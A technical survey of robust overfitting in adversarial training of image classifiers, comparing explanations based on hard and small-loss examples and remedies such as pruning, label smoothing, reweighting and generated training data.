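If a minority of training images causes most of the late rise in robust test error, a simple remedy is to stop training on them. Researchers disagree about which images those are. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed examples that the network already fitted well, and the late rise vanished. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* attribute the rise to the examples that are hardest for the network to fit. The findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the papers measure difficulty differently.

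### Current loss and average loss

Yu and colleagues count an example as small-loss if its loss under attack is below a threshold at the current training step, regardless of its loss at earlier steps.

Liu and colleagues average each example's loss under attack over all training epochs, then rank the examples. If $\bar{L}(x)$ is the average loss of example $x$, its score is

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big),$$

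where $\tilde{x}$ is an example drawn at random from the same dataset. The score is the share of examples with a higher average loss, with ties counting half. It is close to 0 for the hardest examples and close to 1 for the easiest.

The ranking of training examples by loss on PGD-attacked images hardly depends on the network or the training time. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a Wide ResNet-34, or doubling the training time, changed the average example's score by less than 0.04, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third. Ranking by loss on clean images instead changed it by 0.17, so the ranking depends more on whether the images are attacked than on the architecture.

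*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* uses a simpler measure, how often the network misclassifies each image during training. Liu and colleagues found that rankings by average error and by average loss correlate at about 0.95, so the two measures pick out much the same images.

An example can be both hard and small-loss. Suppose the small-loss threshold is 1.5, and one image has a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100, for an average of 1.75. Another image has a steady loss of 1.2. The first image is harder by average loss, but by the end of training both are small-loss examples, and the first has the lower loss.

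### Removing examples by their current loss

Yu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes. With weak attacks, robust test error did not rise late in training, and most training examples had a small loss. With stronger attacks, it did rise, and the training examples had a wide mixture of small and large losses. This suggested two experiments at radius 8/255. The first was to remove large-loss examples, which would make the mixture look more like the one under a weak attack. The second was to remove small-loss examples, which the strong attack had failed to make difficult.

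Removing small-loss examples eliminated the late rise, but removing large-loss examples did not. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under an $\ell_2$ attack and on a Wide ResNet. Small-loss examples were removed from the start of training, and large-loss examples from epoch 100, because removing the latter early would have made training unstable. Both removals covered the period of the late rise.

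Yu and colleagues then separated examples whose loss was already small before the cut from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the late rise. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, so attacks of the same size no longer make these examples difficult, and that fitting such weakened examples does harm.

The experiment also has a simpler interpretation. An image drops out of the weight update whenever its loss falls below the threshold and returns if its loss rises again, so the network can't fit any image very closely, including those that were hard for most of training. The result is good evidence that close fitting causes the late rise in robust test error, but it doesn't show that images that were easy all along are especially responsible.

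*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their loss in the third epoch of fast one-step training and permanently discarded some of them. Discarding the easy, low-loss images reduced both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack the most. Discarding high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy, and it lowered robust accuracy only slightly more than random removal did. The network thus needs the images it learns first, even if fitting them too closely later is harmful.

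### The evidence against hard examples

Liu and colleagues used PGD to train ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust test error rose late in training when the images were chosen at random, but not when they were the easiest ones. Training on the hardest images failed, and changing the optimizer or its learning rate never brought robust test accuracy clearly above the 10% expected from guessing.

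The hardest images aren't useless in themselves. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* compared ordinary and adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest images, using a Wide ResNet-28-10:

| Training images | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Robust error, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 21.5 | 38.4 | 60.4 |
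| 10,000 hardest | 22.4 | 80.1 | 91.3 |

With ordinary training, the two sets are almost equally useful. This suggests that most of the hardest images are labelled correctly, although Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled images among the very hardest. Most of the difficulty seems to arise when an attack alters the images.

Both papers also followed hard examples through training on the full dataset. Liu and colleagues divided the images into ten groups by difficulty. The loss of the easiest group fell first, and the losses of the harder groups fell fastest late in training, while robust test error was rising. In the other paper, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb at the learning-rate cut, just as robust test accuracy began to drop, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change. The timing fits the explanation, but much else changes at the cut,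 so these curves can't establish the cause.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also compared training with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Accuracy on them under attack reached 100% when they were included and was 0% when they were left out. The network did well on the 5,000 easiest images even when it had never seen them. The 0% is partly a result of the selection, since the paper chose images that networks kept getting wrong. Still, training on the other 45,000 images did not help the network classify the hardest 5,000 under attack, so when they were included, it probably learned them from their individual details.

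#### Theoretical arguments

A calculation in the same paper shows why attacks make hard examples matter more. In a linear classifier with two classes, an image's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 minus the probability of its correct class. Suppose a hard image lies 0.5 from the decision boundary and an easy one lies 4 away. An attack that moves each image 1 unit towards the boundary raises the hard image's influence from 0.38 to 0.62, but the easy one's only from 0.02 to 0.05. The paper proves that an attack widens the difference in influence between two such images as long as its size is less than half the sum of their distances from the boundary.

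Liu and colleagues calculated the effect on test error for a linear model. The training examples all come from difficulty level $l$, in which the centres of the two classes lie at a distance $r_l$ on either side of the origin. A larger $r_l$ means easier examples. The test set mixes several levels in proportions $p_k$, and robust test error is

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l,\epsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \epsilon\big).$$

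Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $g$ grows with $r_l$, so easier training examples give a lower error. The difference in error between training on easy and hard examples also grows with the attack size $\epsilon$. For test examples with $r_k = 2$, if $g$ is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.5 after training on hard ones, the errors without an attack are 3.6% and 15.9%. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ they are 9.7% and 30.9%, so the difference rises from 12 to 21 points.

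The theorem requires far more input dimensions than training examples. For 10,000 examples it requires over 900,000 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. It also compares models trained on a single level of difficulty, so it doesn't cover how the error changes during a training run on mixed data.

For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change with its input. The bound increases with

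$$\gamma = \sigma_l^2 + h^2 - C,$$

where $\sigma_l^2$ measures how ambiguous the labels are at level $l$, $h$ is the smallest distance by which the attack can move the model's output on a training example, and $C$ is the mean squared error on attacked training examples. Harder examples, larger attacks and a closer fit all raise it. In experiments at radius 8/255, an estimated upper limit on the constant was 39 times higher after training on the 10,000 hardest images than on the 10,000 easiest. A lower bound in the theory and an upper limit in the experiment do not pin down the actual constant, but both are higher for harder examples.

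*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* models memorization more directly. Normal examples contain a robust feature, while hard examples instead have a "memorization feature" that identifies them in training but is unreliable on new images. After training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, the classifier weights the two features in the ratio $m:n$, and the paper proves that robust accuracy falls as $n$ grows. However, the proof requires a classifier with a non-zero bias, meaning one that favors one class. With zero bias, which is the natural choice because the model's two classes are symmetric, robust accuracy does not depend on $n$.

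### Pruning the hardest images

Pruning means removing images from the training set permanently. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* pruned 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, either the easiest or the hardest:

| Images removed | Robust test error (%) | Clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.20 | 12.81 |
| 10,000 easiest | 50.29 | 12.73 |
| 10,000 hardest | 46.64 | 15.30 |

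These errors are for a Wide ResNet-28-10 at radius 8/255. The paper's table omits the attack and the checkpoint, but its baseline matches a result elsewhere in the paper under the adaptive auto attack (A³), a faster relative of AutoAttack. According to an appendix, the related pruning curves show results for each model's best checkpoint. The 1.56-point gain from removing the hardest images is therefore almost certainly a difference between two best checkpoints. That would make it a gain on top of early stopping, though it may also depend on early stopping.

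Pruning the 5,000 hardest images lowered the final model's robust error under A³ from 53.93% to 51.19%. This 2.7-point improvement still left it 3.0 points worse than the best checkpoint trained without pruning, which had an error of 48.20%.

Giving those 5,000 images random labels instead of removing them raised final robust error by 0.4 points and clean error by 4.5. The correct labels of the hardest images therefore improve accuracy on clean images considerably but barely improve it on attacked ones.

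#### Why the gains stay small

Pruning removes useful information along with the harmful examples. In the table above, removing the 10,000 hardest images lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points, which is more than the gain in robustness. Having less training data also hurts robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed a random 20% of CIFAR-10 in fast training, robust error under AutoAttack rose from 55.4% to 60.4%. Pruning hard images therefore helps only if the benefit of removing them outweighs the loss of data.

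In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the benefit of removing training images peaked at about 20% and declined after that. The best share to remove changed with the attack radius, and the benefit shrank at smaller radii. There is no clear boundary between harmful and useful images, so a fixed cutoff will always remove some useful ones.

Liu and colleagues found that hard examples help if training stops early. They trained on the easiest 10,000 images, then on larger sets that added progressively harder images. The checkpoints chosen using held-out images kept improving as the training set grew to full size, but the final models did not always improve.

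The two results may differ because of class balance. Liu and colleagues kept the classes equal in their main subset experiments, while the other paper mostly removed the hardest images regardless of class, and a few classes contain a disproportionate share of those images. When the other paper pruned 10% of the images under TRADES, robust error fell from 45.92% to 45.36% with unrestricted pruning, but only to 45.78% when the same number of images came from every class. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on fewer images of easily confused classes rather than from avoiding memorization.

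### How both findings could be true

When the network memorizes a hard example after the learning-rate cut, the example's loss becomes small. Liu and colleagues would still call it hard, because its loss was high for most of training. Yu and colleagues go by current loss, so they would count it among the converted examples that they mostly blame for the late rise in robust test error. On this account, both groups are describing the same harmful process.

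This reconciliation is an inference, since none of the three papers measures how much the two sets of images overlap. But it explains why removing small-loss examples works. Training drops a hard image from the weight update as soon as its loss falls below the threshold, before the network can finish memorizing it.

Removing large-loss examples from epoch 100 onward did not prevent the late rise in robust test error. This result is harder to explain. If memorizing the hardest images caused the whole rise, the removal should have prevented it, because those images would have had little chance to convert.

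Pruning leads to a similar conclusion. With the hardest 10% of images pruned, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a robust error of 47.44% in its main comparison and 51.19% at the end of training. That is a rise of about 3.8 points, compared with 5.7 without pruning. The comparison is rough because the two pruned figures come from different runs, one pruned at the start and the other at epoch 90, but about two thirds of the late rise seems to remain after pruning.

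The hardest images are probably only some of those that the network learns to classify correctly under attack late in training. In the training log that Rice, Wong and Kolter published, the network misclassified 54% of attacked training images just before the learning-rate cut. In the plain run by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, the network misclassified only 10.7% at the end. If these runs are typical, the network learns more than 20,000 of CIFAR-10's training images late in training, and the hardest 5,000 can make up at most a quarter of them. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the loss on moderately hard images also fell quickly during this period.

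A simple, direct test would be to list the images whose loss first falls below the threshold after the cut, look up their earlier average loss, and remove the hard and moderately hard ones separately.

### Keeping the loss above a minimum

Removing small-loss examples shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues proposed keeping them and raising their loss. In minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), the program attacks each batch as usual and compares every image's loss with a minimum, $\ell_{\min}$. Images with losses above the minimum contribute normally to the weight update. For the others, the program first increases the loss in one of two ways.

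**Loss scaling** multiplies any image loss $\ell_i$ below a chosen minimum $\ell_{\min}$ by $\ell_{\min}/\ell_i$, which raises it to the minimum. With a minimum of 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.3 has five times its usual influence on the update. Scaling also keeps the gradient on the correct logit from shrinking as the network becomes confident. When the correct class has a probability of 0.99, scaling raises the gradient's magnitude from 0.01 to about 1.49. Yu and colleagues compare this to a very high learning rate that keeps the network from converging on these images.

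**Weight perturbation** adapts adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) by calculating the harmful change to the weights from small-loss images only:

$$v \propto \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathbb{1}(\ell_i \le \ell_{\min})\,\ell_i.$$

The program scales $v$ much as AWP does, then uses the loss of the small-loss images at $\theta + v$. This raises their loss as a group, but doesn't guarantee that every image reaches the minimum.

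The table shows robust test error for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The last column compares each final model's error under AutoAttack with that of the best checkpoint from plain training.

| Method | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, final (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.71 | 55.57 | 52.01 | 57.92 | – |
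| Loss scaling | 43.10 | 43.13 | 71.88 | 73.07 | −21.06 |
| AWP | 44.46 | 45.36 | 50.06 | 50.31 | 1.70 |
| Weight perturbation | 41.52 | 42.35 | 49.30 | 49.68 | 2.33 |

Loss scaling greatly reduces robust error under PGD-20, but its best error is almost 29 points higher under AutoAttack, far worse than that of plain training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of loss scaling, which makes models sensitive to attacks that rescale the logits. They included this version mainly to test their explanation of robust overfitting, but it is weak support because a model with an error above 70% has little robustness left to lose late in training. On CIFAR-100, loss scaling did worse than early stopping even under PGD-20.

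Weight perturbation works much better, removing nearly all of the late rise in robust test error while keeping the low clean error of a long run (15.2%, compared with 17.9% for the early-stopped plain model). Under AutoAttack, it improves on early stopping by 2.4 points with a Wide ResNet-34-10, and by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on SVHN with the smaller network. Its final model is 3.0 points better than AWP under PGD-20 but only 0.6 points better under AutoAttack.

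One reason the two methods perform so similarly may be that a large part of the data counts as "small-loss". A loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, and most images it classifies correctly under attack will have a lower loss. On CIFAR-100 the minimum is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing. The method therefore acts on most of what the network has learned, rather than only on unusually easy images.

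As the minimum loss increased, the late rise in robust test error on CIFAR-10 shrank steadily, but at values above 1.5, robust accuracy also declined, and training eventually collapsed. When Yu and colleagues instead lowered the loss of small-loss examples, the late rise remained and robustness got worse.

### Giving hard examples less weight

Reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues set an image's weight in proportion to the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack, so hard images count less. They tested this in a fast method that trains a Wide ResNet-34 for 38 epochs and reuses attacks from earlier epochs. The final robust error under AutoAttack was 53.9%, compared with a published 55.5% for the same method without reweighting. Replacing most of each one-hot label with a running average of the network's own predictions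 gave 48.8%. The comparison does not include an early-stopped baseline, so some of these improvements may come only from undoing a rise in robust error late in training.

Reweighting also helped a little in fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-10 model on 500,000 extra images. After five epochs, robust error was 43.6% with reweighting and 44.5% without it.

In standard PGD training, the same reweighting failed badly. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports 78.1% robust error under A³ and 74.1% clean error using the published code. A plausible reason is that images the network can't yet classify get little weight, so it never learns to classify them. Using a fixed difficulty score from earlier in training avoids this loop. In the same paper, reweighting images by such a score lowered robust error from 48.2% to 46.8%.

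Liu and colleagues argue that other successful methods also work by avoiding hard examples. Instance-adaptive training gives each image its own attack radius, which grows when the network classifies the attacked image correctly and shrinks when it doesn't. Easier images tended to end with larger radii (a correlation of 0.84), so hard images received weaker attacks. Self-adaptive training gave the hardest tenth of the images a weight of only about 0.4, compared with almost 1 for the easiest.

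Their counterexample is a method that gives more weight to images that PGD breaks quickly. It appeared robust until other researchers designed an attack for it, and Liu and colleagues take this failure as support for their view. But the loss scaling tested by Yu and colleagues gives more weight to images that are harder for PGD to break, and it fails in a similar way. More likely, strongly uneven weights distort the logits and make PGD a weaker attack, whichever images get more weight.

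### Softening the labels of hard examples

The main remedy in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* is difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS). For the first 90 epochs, the program records how often the network misclassifies each clean image, then scales the results to a difficulty $s_i$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the label gives the correct class a probability of

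$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label. An image with a difficulty of 0.2 gets 0.9 for its correct class, and the hardest gets 0.5. The network can still learn from hard images, but it has less reason to become certain about them, which is the kind of memorization that Dong, Xu and colleagues blamed on one-hot labels.

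The paper compares DPLS with pruning the hardest 10% of images and with uniform label smoothing. The table gives robust test error under A³ for a Wide ResNet-28-10 at radius 8/255:

| Dataset | PGD training (%) | Pruning (%) | Uniform smoothing (%) | DPLS (%) | Gain from DPLS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.20 | 47.44 | 48.01 | 45.97 | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.64 | 71.95 | 72.33 | 70.67 | 1.97 |
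| SVHN | 64.80 | 59.13 | 61.56 | 57.99 | 6.81 |
| STL-10 | 66.88 | 66.85 | 67.95 | 65.25 | 1.63 |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS gains more than pruning and leaves clean error almost unchanged, at 12.9%. Uniform smoothing softens the labels by about the same amount on average but gains only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating the softening on hard images. DPLS also reduces training accuracy on the hardest images, as expected if it prevents memorization.

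The SVHN result needs more caution because the error fell by 23.7 points under PGD, more than three times the reduction under A³. The paper identifies gradient masking as the likely cause and relies on the A³ figure.

Measuring difficulty early works surprisingly well. When the program counted mistakes over only the first 10 epochs, CIFAR-10 error was 46.7%, compared with 46.0% when it counted up to epoch 90. The program can thus identify most of the relevant images long before the network starts to memorize them. The choice of measure matters more than the timing. Scoring by average cross-entropy gave an error of 47.3%, an improvement less than half as large as that from counting mistakes.

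DPLS helps less when combined with stronger training methods. It lowered robust error by 1.1 points with TRADES and by 0.55 points with TRADES and AWP. In a 200-epoch comparison, robust error was 46.0% with DPLS, 44.1% with DPLS and weight averaging, 46.5% with the recipe from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, and 47.2% with temporal ensembling.

### Pruning a dataset with a million synthetic images

Pruning should do less harm when there are plenty of images. Maroto and Frossard (2024) tested this in *PUMA* by adding a million images from a generative model to CIFAR-10 and training a ResNet-18 with TRADES and weight averaging. They measured robust error at the end of training with only the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those under AutoAttack or A³.

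| Training set | Robust test error (%) | Clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 41.43 | 12.13 |
| Without the hardest 12% | 41.60 | 13.95 |
| Without the easiest 22% | 42.60 | 11.13 |
| Without a random 22% | 41.73 | 12.36 |

Early in training, when the network had seen fewer different images, removing the hardest ones improved robustness relative to random pruning. Later in training it no longer does, and it still raises clean error. Maroto and Frossard explain the change with a simple linear classifier that learns from another classifier's labels. Examples near the decision boundary carry the most information about where it lies, but a model with too little data overfits to them. Once data is plentiful, removing these examples mostly loses information.

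PUMA removes the easiest training images and weakens the attack on the hardest ones. It uses an existing robust model to estimate each image's margin, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and discards the images with the largest margins. If a remaining image has a margin below the usual attack radius of 8/255, PUMA reduces the radius to that margin. If the model already misclassifies an image, PUMA perturbs the image to lower its loss instead of raising it.

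PUMA left robust error essentially unchanged, at 41.5%, but cut clean error from 12.1% to 8.6%. Most of this reduction came from adjusting the attacks, and pruning added a smaller improvement.

PUMA did not transfer well to a harder dataset, a 100-class selection from ImageNet-21K. Adjusting the attacks lowered clean error from 61.7% to 56.3% but raised robust error from 85.4% to 87.0%. Pruning a further 10% of the images raised robust error to 92.8%. More than 80% of the images in this dataset had a margin below 8/255, so PUMA trained the network mostly on attacks weaker than the test attacks.

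## How much of the remaining error more data removes

Even at its best checkpoint, an ordinary adversarially trained network misclassifies nearly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. None of this error comes from the rise in robust test error later in training, so a method could prevent robust overfitting completely and still leave all of this error in place.

In the 110-epoch training log discussed earlier, the best checkpoint has a robust test error of 47.4%. It misclassifies 18.9% of test images without an attack, and the attack adds the other 28.5 points. Its error on attacked training images was almost as high as its robust test error, so the network still had a lot to learn, but further training on the same 50,000 images mostly taught it details specific to those images. More images should let it keep learning for longer, and experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Extra data has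 lowered robust test error by nine points or more beyond early stopping, whereas most of the remedies above lower it by one to three.

### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. Their main model has two equally likely classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is a vector with $d$ entries,

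$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In any one entry, noise of that size swamps the signal, but a classifier can pool all $d$ entries.

A simple classifier multiplies each of $n$ training examples by its label, averages the results into a vector $w$, and predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. With a single example, its error is at most 1% with high probability.

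A rough calculation shows why an attack changes this. The average $w$ equals $\theta^*$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each entry. On a new example, the signal contributes about $d$ to the score for the correct class. An attacker who can change every entry by $\epsilon$ shifts each one against the sign of the matching entry of $w$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s entries. When $w$ is mostly noise, that sum is close to $d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack therefore succeeds unless $n$ is at least about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. The attacker makes the noise in all entries of $w$ count in the same direction, whereas without an attack it largely cancels out.

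No cleverer method avoids the problem. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\theta^*$ is drawn at random and

$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is almost as bad as guessing. With so few examples, the best available estimate of $\theta^*$ is small in every entry. An attacker can subtract it from new examples of one class and add it to those of the other, after which the two classes look the same. For a fixed $\epsilon$, robustness thus takes about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as accuracy, apart from the logarithm. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, but the theorem's constants are unspecified, so this is not an estimate for CIFAR-10.

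A different distribution can remove the need for extra data. In their other model, every entry of $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each entry back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with $\epsilon < 1$, so one example is enough for robustness too. A similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, a dataset of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

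The theorem doesn't prove that 50,000 photographs are too few. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than their model assumes. The bound also applies to algorithms that must work for most values of $\theta^*$, whereas a convolutional network has built-in assumptions that suit photographs. The theorem doesn't involve training time, so it could explain a large robust generalization gap but not why robust test error rises late in a run.

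Their experiments on real images are consistent with the theory. When they trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Extra photographs

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images to the training set, using an ordinary classifier to label them. This lowered the best robust test error of a PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD-10 from 46.7% with early stopping alone to 40.2%, a reduction of 6.5 points.

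The final checkpoints look much worse, with an average error of 47.1% over the last five epochs and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The usual calculation gives a late rise of 6.9 points and a gain beyond early stopping of −0.4 points. The error swung up and down instead of climbing steadily, and Rice and colleagues attribute the difference to this variance. With 10,000 test images, random sampling accounts for only about half a point, so the swings are real differences between checkpoints, and held-out images could identify a good one.

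Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in their work on weight averaging that the same kind of data eliminated the late rise in robust test error on a Wide ResNet-28-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a larger Wide ResNet-70-16 had a robust test error of 42.9% without additional photographs and 34.1% with them. The Tiny Images collection has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers another reason to look for substitutes.

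### Recombining the original images

Data augmentation is the simplest substitute for more data. Cutout and mixup did not beat early stopping when Rice, Wong and Kolter tried them, but Rebuffi and colleagues got better results by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Their most successful augmentation was CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another.

Without averaging, the best checkpoint with CutMix was no better than the best with ordinary random cropping. But robust error with CutMix stayed level after the learning-rate cut, and averaging helps most when the error stays level. With averaging in both cases, CutMix lowered robust test error from 45.6% to 42.5% for a Wide ResNet-28-10 and from 42.8% to 39.9% for a Wide ResNet-70-16. Both comparisons used checkpoints chosen on held-out images and attacked with AutoAttack plus one further attack, so the gains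 of about three points come on top of early stopping and averaging.

CutMix helped a ResNet-18 less than it helped the larger Wide ResNet-28-10. It lowered the ResNet-18's robust error by 1.8 points but raised its clean error from 16.9% to 19.4%, whereas the larger network's clean error fell. The smaller network probably lacked the capacity to learn from the harder images.

### Generated images

A generative model can produce as many new images as one likes. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained classifiers on images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Gowal and colleagues developed the method further:

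1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original 50,000 images.
2. Generate a large number of new images and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

Even unrealistic generated images can reduce robust error. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from it. Adding them to the training data lowered the robust error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 by 0.9 points. A million images from the diffusion model DDPM lowered it by 6.3 points, and a million from another type of generator, StyleGAN2, lowered it by 3.7. StyleGAN2 scored better on a standard measure of image quality, but the DDPM images covered the range of real images more evenly.

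*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, EDM, with nearly the same training method. The table gives robust test error on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The rows for DDPM and for no generated images include one more attack.

| Generated images | Epochs with generated images | ResNet-18 (%) | Wide ResNet-28-10 (%) | Wide ResNet-70-16 (%) |
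|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4 | 45.6 | 42.9 |
| 1 million, DDPM | 400 | – | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 41.5 | 36.6 | 33.9 |
| 1 million, EDM | 400 | – | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| 50 million, EDM | 1,600 or 2,000 | – | 32.8 | 29.3 |

One million EDM images reduced the Wide ResNet-28-10's robust error as much as a hundred million DDPM images with five times the training. Image quality matters less once it is fairly high. When Wang, Pang and colleagues cut EDM's generation steps from 20 to 10, robust error rose by only half a point. With 5 steps, the images were clearly further from the real data by the standard measure, and robust error rose to 42.2%, which was still lower than with no generated images.

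These gains limit what the theory of Schmidt and colleagues can explain. Both generators learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so they added no outside information. A limit on what any algorithm can learn from 50,000 images would also apply to an algorithm that trains a generator as one of its steps. The fall from 42.9% to 29.3% on the same network therefore shows that adversarial training had been making poor use of the original dataset, and that the dataset itself was not what kept the error at 42.9%.

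### Data, network size and training length

The cleanest test of data volume comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues, who trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. They defined an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of dataset size, so every run had the same number of training steps. They used weight averaging in all runs and measured robust test error with AutoAttack.

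| Generated images | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.63 | 54.71 | 9.08 | – |
| 50,000 | 44.29 | 51.15 | 6.86 | −5.52 |
| 100,000 | 41.15 | 46.58 | 5.43 | −0.95 |
| 200,000 | 40.09 | 40.89 | 0.80 | 4.74 |
| 500,000 | 37.24 | 37.23 | −0.01 | 8.40 |
| 1 million | 36.65 | 36.50 | −0.15 | 9.13 |
| 50 million | 35.47 | 35.49 | 0.02 | 10.14 |

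More data removes the late rise in robust test error and also lowers the best checkpoint's error. With 500,000 generated images, the final model's robust test error is 17.5 points lower than the plain run's. Early stopping could have removed 9.1 of those points, but not the other 8.4.

The gains appear to run out after a million images, partly because the training length is fixed. Over 400 epochs, a run processes 20 million images, about 14 million of them generated. A set of 100,000 generated images is repeated about 140 times and a set of a million about 14 times, while most of a set of 50 million is never used. Each original image appears 120 times instead of 400. That reduction alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting, because the run with 50,000 generated images had the same reduction and its late rise was still 6.9 points.

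Whether longer training lowers or raises the error depends on whether the network keeps seeing new images. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, the final error fell from 36.2% after 400 epochs to 34.4% after 800 and 32.7% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised the best checkpoint's error from 45.4% to 46.9%.

Larger networks also lower robust error. In the results from Gowal and colleagues, moving from the ResNet-18 to the Wide ResNet-70-16 lowered it by 6.5 points without generated images and by 7.6 points with a hundred million. Adding those images and training longer lowered it by 7.9 points on the smallest network and 9.0 on the largest. The two improvements are therefore nearly additive, with a slightly larger gain when a large network has plenty of data.

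The gains from more data and from augmentation overlap much more. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that CutMix raised robust error by half a point when the training set included a million EDM images. None of the five augmentation methods they tried improved on random cropping and flipping. Maroto and Frossard found that pruning the hardest images also stops helping at this scale.

### Larger images and more classes

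Generated data also helps on other small-image datasets. On CIFAR-100, 50 million EDM images lowered the robust error of the Wide ResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack from about 70% to 57.3%. On SVHN, the same number of images lowered the robust error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 43.2% to 36.0%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, generated images reduced robust error much more when the generator had been trained on outside data. A million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet lowered the error from 78.4% to 76.6%. When Wang, Pang and colleagues used a generator trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which contains many more real photographs than the classifier's training set, the error fell to 68.7%.

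On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used five million generated images, which lowered the robust error of a ResNet-152 only from 55.6% to 54.7% at radius 4/255, and that of a ResNet-50 by just 0.2 points. They attribute the ResNet-50's weaker result to its limited capacity.

### The best results so far

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved the lowest robust error on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their Wide ResNet-94-16 has a robust test error of 26.3% under AutoAttack and a clean error of 6.3%. They trained it on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original dataset.

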